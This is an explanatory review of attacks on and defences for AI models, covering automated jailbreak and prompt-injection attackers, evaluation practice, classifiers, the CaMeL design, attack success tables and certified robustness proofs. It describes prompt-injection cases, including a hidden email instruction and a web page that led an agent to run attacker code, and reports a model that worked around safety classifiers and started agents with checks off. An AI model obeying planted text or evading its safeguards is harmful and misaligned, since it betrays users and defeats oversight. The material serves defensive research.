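Whether a system has been broken depends on what counts as breaking it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still said nobody had found a "universal jailbreak" for its model Claude Mythos. Anthropic classed a jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially narrow and non-universal. Both statements can be true, but "no universal jailbreak" does not mean "no jailbreak".

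### Can AI do the attacking?

If adaptive attacks need an expert's time, most defences will never face a proper one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can do the work instead. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 46 whose defences against adversarial images they could run. These papers yielded 51 implementations, and the researchers added 24 cleaner versions written as teaching exercises. An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce altered images within a fixed budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original level.

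In the first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. Old, untidy code was a large obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library. Failures caused by difficult code are not evidence that a defence is robust. In the conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents combined broke 37%.

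This benchmark seems to have no published scores for 2026 models, and the 2025 figures are surely out of date. Other work shows how far automated attacks have advanced. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested their own attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 published ones. Against an OpenAI safety filter, the best published method succeeded on 48% of 40 test requests and the best new one on 80%. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%, even though the agents had developed the algorithm on unrelated models. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and their attacks need full access to the target's parameters.

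Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI removed much of that limitation in *GPT-Red* (2026). They trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defending models, so that each side's progress made the other's task harder. GPT-Red can alter only one item that the target reads, such as a search result, and gets a limited number of queries. On scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025, it found more successful attacks than the human contestants had. The human lead that Nasr and colleagues measured had therefore disappeared within a year, at least on this kind of task. However, GPT-Red often has access to the target's token probabilities, which an outside attacker may not.

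OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model to date against prompt injection, though Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". Because GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red, its resistance to GPT-Red is weaker evidence of robustness than the same result would be for a model that was not. An attacker built separately would be a more informative test.

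### What "no known attack" now means

When an expert needed several weeks to break a defence, "no known attack" often meant that nobody had tried. An attempt now costs very little. The agents in the first version of AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so even the most expensive could attack all 75 defences for about $280. Expense is therefore no longer a good reason for a developer not to run such an attack.

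A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defence when the attacker is better. Suppose, from experience, that 90% of new defences can be broken. If an automated attacker breaks 37% of the breakable ones, a defence that survives it still has an 85% chance of being breakable. If the attacker breaks 95% of them, that chance falls to 31%. Better attackers also make old results go out of date sooner. A defence that withstood the agents of early 2025 has passed a test that is probably easy by the standard of current agents. A claim that a defence has no known attack should therefore include the date, the name of the attacker and the amount of computation used.

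Repeated failures by the same attacker are weaker evidence that a defence works than they appear to be. If the 15,000 failed attacks on the program-code filter had been independent draws, they would put the true success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. Even then, that limit would not apply to a new attacker with a new idea, because their attacks would not be draws from the same pool.

### What a credible test needs

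*Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which examines defences that monitor a model's internal activity, describes adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It cites a re-test of Circuit Breakers in which three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation raised its success rate to 100%. Calling an evaluation adaptive is therefore not enough to make it credible. The failures since 2018 suggest that a developer should do at least the following.

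- State the threat model, including how many attempts the attacker gets. Give the testers the defence's full design.
- Run several kinds of attack. *Claudini* proposes attack algorithms devised by AI agents as the minimum, and Nasr and colleagues recommend adding skilled people, since surviving an automated attack is necessary but does not establish robustness.
- Check that the attack works by running it on the undefended model and, for images, by raising the budget until it succeeds.
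- Have people verify the successes and a sample of the failures, and keep the judge separate from the defence.
- Report success after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts, along with how many ordinary tasks the system still completes.
- Record the version and date, repeat the test when the product changes, and let outsiders attack it.

Few developers can do all of this for every release. The automated parts take little effort to repeat, so people can spend their time on new designs and on systems where a failure would do serious harm.

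### Attackers with few attempts

Some practitioners object that worst-case tests exaggerate the danger. Rando and colleagues report the view that layers of imperfect protection may be enough in practice. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A real attacker may get only a few tries before someone notices.

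The paper's own data give this objection some support. In the contest, only 0.2% of attempts against one version of GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching succeeded. At that rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure carries a 5% risk of a permanent block, the chance of succeeding before being blocked is about 4%. Under that risk, a defence also helps if it forces the attacker to make more attempts. In the scenarios where the automated search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 queries to beat undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 with PIGuard in place.

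The argument that attackers have few attempts is strongest for a service that can see every attempt and link them to one person. It is weaker for prompt injection, because an attacker can practise on their own account with the same assistant and send the victim only the text that worked, just as a road-sign attacker could practise on a rented car. The provider might still spot the practice runs, unless the assistant uses an open-weight model, in which case the attacker can practise unobserved on a private computer. A developer who relies on attackers having few attempts should therefore also test the monitoring and blocking against someone who spreads attempts over many accounts or practises elsewhere.

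## What protects language models and agents from hostile text?

A language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read, because it receives both in one sequence of tokens. It computes each new token from all the earlier ones, using the same parameters. Developers mark where the user's request ends and other text, such as a fetched email, begins, and they train the model to give that text less authority. This training makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in the email, but nothing in the computation prevents it from doing so.

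Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a database attack that can be reliably prevented. For example, a shop's website might look up customers by name. A carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can change what the database does by typing part of a command. A well-written program sends the command with a blank for the name and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it can only treat what the visitor typed as a name. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds no match.

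Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that earlier surveys of web security generally assume predictable processing and clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted material. A language model, which interprets ordinary language, provides neither.

Perfect labels would not solve the problem either, because the email is supposed to influence the agent. (An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account or a web browser.) If a user says "deal with Sam's email", the agent has to act on what Sam asks. Whether "please send me the March figures" is a legitimate request depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and a malicious request may be worded identically. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved inside the model. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote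 in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Training a model to refuse or ignore

Developers train a model on examples of harmful requests and planted instructions, rewarding it for refusing the requests and for continuing the user's task when it meets planted instructions. This training adds almost no computation to each answer, but too much of it makes a model refuse legitimate work.

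Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model refuses malicious requests and how often it helps with permitted ones. The two are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. With the outer safeguards off, testers gave the model 61 malicious requests, such as help with malware, and 61 permitted ones on sensitive security topics, ten times each. It refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Claude Opus 5 was more permissive, at 83.6% and 99.7%. The requests came from a fixed list, so these figures don't measure how the model responds when someone rewords a request it has refused.

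Training models to resist planted instructions has also had uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely followed hostile instructions in the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Someone attacking another person's agent would have to use tools or outside content.

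### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A separate classifier can stop a harmful exchange that the model itself would not have refused. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, then translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Developers train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as the main model produces it and can cut it off partway, which helps when a disguised request gets past the first classifier but the answer is plainly harmful.

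The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. In February 2025, Anthropic put a demonstration online and invited the public to attack it. Four people got through all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden request.

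*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks innocent alone may complete a harmful request. Classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. This version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

These classifiers look for dangerous subject matter, which a planted instruction may not contain. For example, "Forward this to the address below" is harmless in most emails. Anthropic therefore runs other checks for prompt injection on what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In Auto Mode, now the default in its programming agent Claude Code, another classifier checks the actions the agent is about to take and blocks those that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both defences.

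Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes two tests of that arrangement. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. His web page led the agent through sensible-looking steps that ended with it running the attacker's code, without ever instructing it to do anything harmful. A check for hostile instructions would find none in such a page, and a check on the agent's actions would find only ordinary ones. The 720 runs in the commissioned test covered only 72 scenarios, so the repetition could not have revealed a kind of attack that none of them contained.

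### Limits on what an agent may do

Permission limits enforced by ordinary software still work when a model and its classifiers have both failed. An email assistant that can write drafts but not send them cannot email private messages to a stranger, so the attack success rate for that harm is zero, even if an adaptive attack takes full control of the model's output.

Willison argues that data theft needs three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Removing any one prevents the theft, but most useful assistants need all three. If an assistant can only draft emails, the user must send each one. Letting it email only existing contacts is more convenient, but does not protect against a contact whose account an attacker has taken over. Blocking email is also not enough if the agent can open web pages, because it can send data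 out in the addresses it requests.

Many products ask the user to approve each risky step, but people who see dozens of these requests a day tend to stop reading them. This is one argument for using an automatic check instead, as Auto Mode does. However, the classifier that does this checking also makes errors, and Rehberger's attack succeeded with Auto Mode in place.

The limit must also be enforced somewhere the agent cannot change it. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it started further agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored exchanges, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no attacker involved. An attacker who gained control of an agent could deliberately use the same openings.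 Giving the agent a read-only password for an email account avoids this weakness, because the mail server enforces the limit.

### One email through CaMeL

Permissions limit which tools an agent has, but untrusted text can still lead the agent to use them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that keeps such text from influencing the decision to use a tool. CaMeL splits the agent into two models and uses an interpreter, an ordinary program that executes code, to carry out every action.

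Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to find the total in Sam's latest email and send it to Priya. Sam's email contains a hidden instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward the past month's messages to an outside address.

1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches Sam's latest email, extracts the total, looks up Priya's address and sends her the total.
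2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches the email. It labels the text with its source and with who may see it.
3. The reading model receives the email and has to return the total. The hidden line may fool it, but this model has no tools, and the program accepts only a number from it.
4. The interpreter gives the number the same label as the email, since the number came from there. It takes Priya's address from the user's own contacts.
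5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the action against a written policy. In this example the policy allows messages to an address that the user's contacts supplied, so the message goes out.

The hidden line has no effect because the program has no step that forwards a month of mail, and the model that wrote the program never read the line.

Separating the two models would not be enough by itself. If the user had asked for the total to go to "the address Sam gives in his email", whoever wrote the email could choose the recipient without adding a step. CaMeL therefore also labels its data. The labels mark the address as coming from untrusted text, so the interpreter either blocks the message or asks the user.

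CaMeL guarantees that no text in the email can make the agent take an action that is missing from the program, or send data where the policy forbids it. The guarantee has no perturbation budget and does not rely on either model resisting the attack, but it does require a bug-free interpreter and correct policies. Priya could still receive a wrong answer, because the email could lead the reading model to return 9,000 when the real total is 900. Some information can also leak indirectly, for instance through how many times the program repeats a step.

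The design rules out tasks in which the agent must read untrusted text before it can decide what to do. "Do whatever Sam asks in his email" is one, because the planning model would have to write the program without access to the email. Much open-ended web research has the same problem, as does software repair in which each step depends on the latest error message. A developer can let the planning model read the untrusted text, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

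On AgentDojo, the set of office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest loss next to the PIGuard filter, which roughly halved the number of tasks completed, although the two tests used different models. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. For routine work with a predictable sequence of steps, CaMeL looks like the better trade-off. It is much harder to build a general-purpose assistant this way.

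### Attack rates on current models

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts and the kind of task the agent was doing. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 90% within 15 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

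Most of the figures that can be used to compare developers come from one security company, Gray Swan. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026, covers models from all the main developers, and Anthropic uses an earlier version of the company's prompt-injection benchmark in its system cards. That version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public contests because they worked on several models. The injection figures from the December tracker are as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

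| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Prompt injection, earlier version | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection, earlier version | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Prompt injection, earlier version | 15 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Prompt injection, December tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open-weight) | Prompt injection, December tracker | 15 | 94.3% |
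| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jailbreaks, chemical / biological weapons | 1 | 1.4% / 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Jailbreaks, chemical / biological weapons | 1 | 5.7% / 6.2% |

On the earlier version, attack success rates within 15 attempts were between 24% and 53% for most models from other developers. In the December tracker, Gemini 4 Argon and its sister model Carbon came first, with Anthropic's models close behind. The two versions contain different attacks, so Argon's 2.3% does not mean it is weaker than Fable 5.1.

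Fable 5.1's attack success rate rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off by 15. Five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would give a success rate of about 1.0%, which matches the test result. The model was more vulnerable when controlling a screen, with a rate of 4.1% within 15 attempts, than when coding, with a rate of 0.3%.

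All these attacks existed before the test, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges. An average over 1,804 of them is also a poor guide to how often the one a real attacker chose would succeed. As Anthropic points out, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If an attack worked on only 0.1% of inboxes, sending it to 100,000 people would still compromise about 100.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a useful measure alongside the success rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found universal jailbreaks within minutes on earlier models but needed several hours on later generations. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. Several hours of skilled work will deter a casual user but not a determined group, which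 can share any working method it finds until the developer blocks it.

A year later, the second half of that finding still seems to hold. Attackers broke all 24 models in a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, succeeding in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant.

### Filters against cyber misuse

Requests about cyberattacks are harder to filter than requests about most other dangerous subjects, because defenders and attackers ask for the same things and the text of a request rarely shows which of them sent it. A company that wants to repair a flaw in its software first has to find it, and may need working attack code to confirm that the repair holds.

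Anthropic restricts cybersecurity work by type of task. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for any user. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters on its successor, Fable 5.2, block writing code that exploits a flaw and penetration testing (attacking a network to find its weaknesses). When the cyber filter is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. Checking who is asking makes up for what the filter cannot determine from the request.

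The main drawback of filters is false alarms. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that something like 5% of ordinary queries set off the original Fable's filters for cyber, biology and AI development combined. Even if a filter were far more precise, most of the requests it blocked would be harmless, because attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at cyber misuse, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Passing blocked requests to an older model makes these mistakes less serious, since the user still gets an answer.

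In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks alone does not show that, because either a more accurate filter or a laxer one would block fewer requests. Attack tests on both versions would be needed to determine which explanation is right.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity, and later searches past use for signs of abuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are rates per request, and an attacker can send many requests. An attacker can also split a break-in into small tasks that look innocent one at a time, so OpenAI has worked on safeguards that draw on several conversations. It applies stricter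 rules to accounts it considers high-risk.

Outsiders have trouble judging whether such filters have failed. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher said they had jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information already public. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own safeguard, and if the researcher was right, publishing the outputs to settle the argument could do harm. An independent body with access to the outputs and usage records could check such claims without making the outputs public.

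Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's filters a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber skills, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. A steady filter error rate is not enough if the model keeps getting better at attacking networks, because the same 8.5% of requests would then give attackers more capable help. Developers usually measure a model's ability to attack networks with the safeguards off.

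## What does a robustness certificate prove, and what does it leave out?

A robustness certificate is a proof that holds against every attack within its budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Refusal rates and attack success rates come from tests, so a better attacker can make them out of date.

There are too many permitted changes to test one by one. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture could only stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the number of possible pictures would have 1,466 digits. A proof has to cover all of them at once, and the two main methods do this by limiting how fast the model's output can change as the input changes.

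### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large a change the vote must survive. If the top label's share of all possible noisy copies is at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

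R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left.

The formula works because noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. An attacker who moves the image a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The classifier that loses votes fastest is one whose boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to that movement. For this worst case, the top label's share falls from p to

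Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

For the worst-case classifier, the share of noisy copies given the original label stays above one half as long as the size of the perturbation, r, is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, p is the share before the perturbation, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so the radius is valid for a network of any size or design.

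Suppose σ is 0.5 and the top label wins 90% of the vote. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.64. At worst, a change of size 0.4 reduces the top label's share to about 68%, so that label still wins.

For a neural network, the program has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. It picks the leading label from a small batch, counts that label's votes in a larger fresh batch and calculates a lower limit for p at a chosen level of confidence. If all n votes agree and the accepted chance of error is α, the lower limit is α^(1/n). With 100,000 unanimous votes and 99.9% confidence, that is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this number is 3.81, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, even for an image the classifier never gets wrong. Ten times as many votes would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ.

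A larger radius therefore needs more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on ImageNet. It used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which limits the certified radius to 3.2 times the noise level, σ. With σ at 0.5, the limit was 1.6, so certified accuracy was 52.4% at radius 1 but zero at radius 2. Doubling the noise raised certified accuracy at radius 2 to 24.0%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 74.4% to 56.0%. The paper's own method chooses a noise level for each image and also certifies that choice. Its accuracy was 74.0% without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2.

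Smoothing works in theory with any classifier, but one trained only on clean images gives scattered votes on noisy ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sharply reduces certified accuracy. Developers can train the classifier on noisy images or use an image generator to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it, as Carlini and other researchers proposed in 2022. Sun and colleagues' figures all rely on such a generator.

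### Dividing the margin by the steepest slope

The Lipschitz method uses a number L, the Lipschitz constant, that limits how much a model's output can change for each unit of change in the input. It doesn't require noise or voting. If s(x) is the score that decides between two labels, an attacker has to change the input x by at least |s(x)|/L to bring the score to zero.

In the linear cat-and-dog example, all 3,072 weights have a size of 0.01. Moving the image a distance of 1 in the ℓ2 norm changes the score by at most 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.554. An image that the model classifies as a cat with 70% probability has a score of 0.85, so its certified radius is 0.85/0.554, or about 1.5. In the ℓ∞ norm, L is the sum of the weights' sizes, 30.72, so the radius is 0.85/30.72, or about 7/255. This agrees with the earlier attack, in which a change of 8/255 was just enough to change the model's label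 from cat to dog.

With more than two labels, the ℓ2 radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 accounts for an attacker who lowers the top score and raises the second-highest with the same change to the input. One run of the network gives both scores, so the certificate takes almost no extra compute once L is known.

Computing L exactly for a neural network is NP-hard (*LiST*, 2026), so no known practical method works for every large network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a simple upper bound, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls it overly pessimistic. Suppose ten layers each double every horizontal difference and leave vertical ones alone, while ten others do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product for all 20 is 2²⁰, or about a million. But no difference doubles more than ten times, so the true constant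 is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Using the product therefore makes the certified radius 1,024 times smaller than the true constant would give.

The usual solution is to build the network from layers whose Lipschitz constants are exactly 1, then train it to produce wide gaps between class scores. Brau and colleagues stress that both steps are necessary, because an accurate L doesn't help if the training images lie close to a decision boundary.

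*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz models had at most 32 million. LipNeXt's weights form orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing the distances between them. The product of the layers' constants therefore stays at 1, without the slack in the 20-layer example. Earlier methods needed a lot of extra computation to keep matrices orthogonal during training. LipNeXt instead makes each update a small rotation, approximates that rotation with little computation, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

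Image networks must also combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually through convolutions, which take weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution applied to one channel at a time preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly reverse the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Its other operations, such as taking absolute values, cannot increase distances either.

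### Tracking ranges through the network

Bound propagation follows a whole set of inputs through the network. In its simplest form, it replaces each pixel value with an interval, such as 112 to 128, and calculates the interval each later value could fall in. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no input in the set can change the answer.

Intervals don't record how values depend on one another. If a network subtracts a value from a copy of itself, the answer is always zero, but if that value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Convex relaxation reduces them by also recording approximate linear relationships between values, which takes more computation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that both methods need special training and become infeasible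 for complex networks or inputs with many values. Brau and colleagues explain that exact verification, which either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, is NP-complete for common network designs.

### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

| Model | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for a small radius | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
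| LipNeXt, trained for a large radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |
| Smoothing with an image generator, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 10,000 |
| The same | 1 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10,000 |
| Smoothing with an image generator, σ = 1 | 2 | 56.0% | 24.0% | 10,000 |

LipNeXt's two results come from separately trained models, so no single model has both 57.0% accuracy and the certificates at radius 1. At radius 1, LipNeXt improved on the best earlier Lipschitz model by about 8 points. At the small radius, it led BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network trained partly on generated images, by 0.5 points. Certified accuracy is still rising slowly with model size. Going from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at the small radius and 1.3 at radius 1.

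Smoothing is far more accurate, but too slow for many uses, such as processing images from a car's camera, which takes dozens every second. In Sun and colleagues' test on small CIFAR-10 images, certifying one image took 14 seconds on a powerful graphics card, or almost 23 seconds with their own method. Their ImageNet models are about six times larger. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers usually certify no more than 1,000 test images because certification is so slow.

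Lin and colleagues reduce this computation by treating most of the network as linear close to the input, so they can calculate the effect of the noise instead of running the network thousands of times. On small devices, this was up to 494 times faster. The guarantee depends on how well the linear approximation fits the real network, so it is weaker than the original proof.

Hu and colleagues also object that smoothing can issue a false certificate by chance, and they consider even a 0.1% risk unacceptable for critical systems. This seems a lesser problem than the computation smoothing requires, because the risk can be greatly reduced with little loss of radius. With 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

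### How small the certified changes are

An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so changing every value by the same amount gives an L2 norm 388 times that amount, 388 being the square root of 150,528. If an attacker spreads a change evenly over the picture, a radius of 36/255 allows each value to move by less than a tenth of one brightness step, and a radius of 1 allows about two-thirds of a step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, and changing every value by one step has a norm of 1.52. A certificate at radius 1 therefore does not guarantee that the answer will stay the same when every value changes by a single step.

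The standard ImageNet test for adversarial training lets each pixel value change by up to 4/255, which can add up to an ℓ2 norm of 6.1. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) give the per-pixel radius for Gaussian noise as the ℓ2 radius divided by the square root of the number of values. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that this conversion gives state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates. But to cover the 4/255 test, the certified ℓ2 radius would have to reach 6.1. With 10,000 noisy copies of an image, that would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.9, nearly twice the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise much under that much noise.

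Hong and colleagues use different amounts of noise for different pixels, so the image keeps more of the detail the classifier needs. This enlarges the certified region in some directions, but the radius that holds in every direction still depends on the pixel with the least noise.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the proofs rather than the models. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' vision transformer was 86.06% accurate under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the best certified accuracy that Sun and colleagues list at that radius is 57.02%. Because these are different models, nobody can tell how much of the 29-point gap comes from loose bounds, accuracy lost to noise, or attacks that testers haven't found yet.

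### Stickers and rotations

A norm describes many attacks poorly. If a sticker covers 5% of an ImageNet picture and changes each value there by half the full range, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 43, far larger than any radius in the table. Rotating the picture by a few degrees changes almost every pixel, even though a person sees the same object. Cullen and colleagues warn that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts.

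A certificate can cover a sticker if the proof sets a limit on the sticker's size. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) mentions a version of smoothing that takes a vote over separate patches of the picture instead of noisy copies. Suppose a classifier votes once for each of 100 patches and a sticker can touch at most four of them. The sticker can move at most four votes from the leading label to its rival, which narrows the lead by eight, so a lead of more than eight votes is safe whatever the sticker looks like. The guarantee holds only for stickers within the assumed size, and the classifier has to recognise objects from small pieces.

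### Edits to text

Certificates for text need a different budget because an attacker can make the text longer or shorter. A natural choice is edit distance, which counts the words or tokens the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies classifiers against such edits by randomly deleting tokens and taking a vote over the classifier's predictions on the shortened texts.

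A simplified case with a fixed deletion rate shows why this works. Suppose the program deletes each token with probability 0.9, and an attacker has replaced r tokens. If the program deletes all r of them, the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. This happens with probability 0.9ʳ, so the attack can lower the winning label's share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. A label that starts with 99% of the vote keeps at least 52% after six replacements, but could lose its majority after seven. Deletion also protects against insertions, because it can remove the tokens the attacker added.

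This certificate needs a classifier that almost always gives the same answer with nine-tenths of the text missing. Deleting that much can do less harm to a long article than to a short message, so AdaptDel adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text. Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods. A few extra edits can produce a gain that large, because the count multiplies with each one. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, five replacements are enough to produce more than 10³⁰ different texts.

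Certificates that cover a limited number of word edits still don't cover paraphrase, which can change nearly every word of a sentence while keeping its meaning. A single edit can also reverse the meaning. If a classifier labels a review as positive with a certificate for one insertion, it must give the same label after someone adds "not" before "recommended", so a valid certificate would guarantee a wrong label.

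### Network traffic

Norms fit better where an input has few values and the defender knows which ones an attacker can set. Li applied smoothing to two language models that detect attacks from descriptions of network traffic. An intruder can choose the size of the packets they send, for example, but not how the server replies. Li therefore added noise only to the features the attacker directly controls, which numbered 14 to 27 depending on the dataset.

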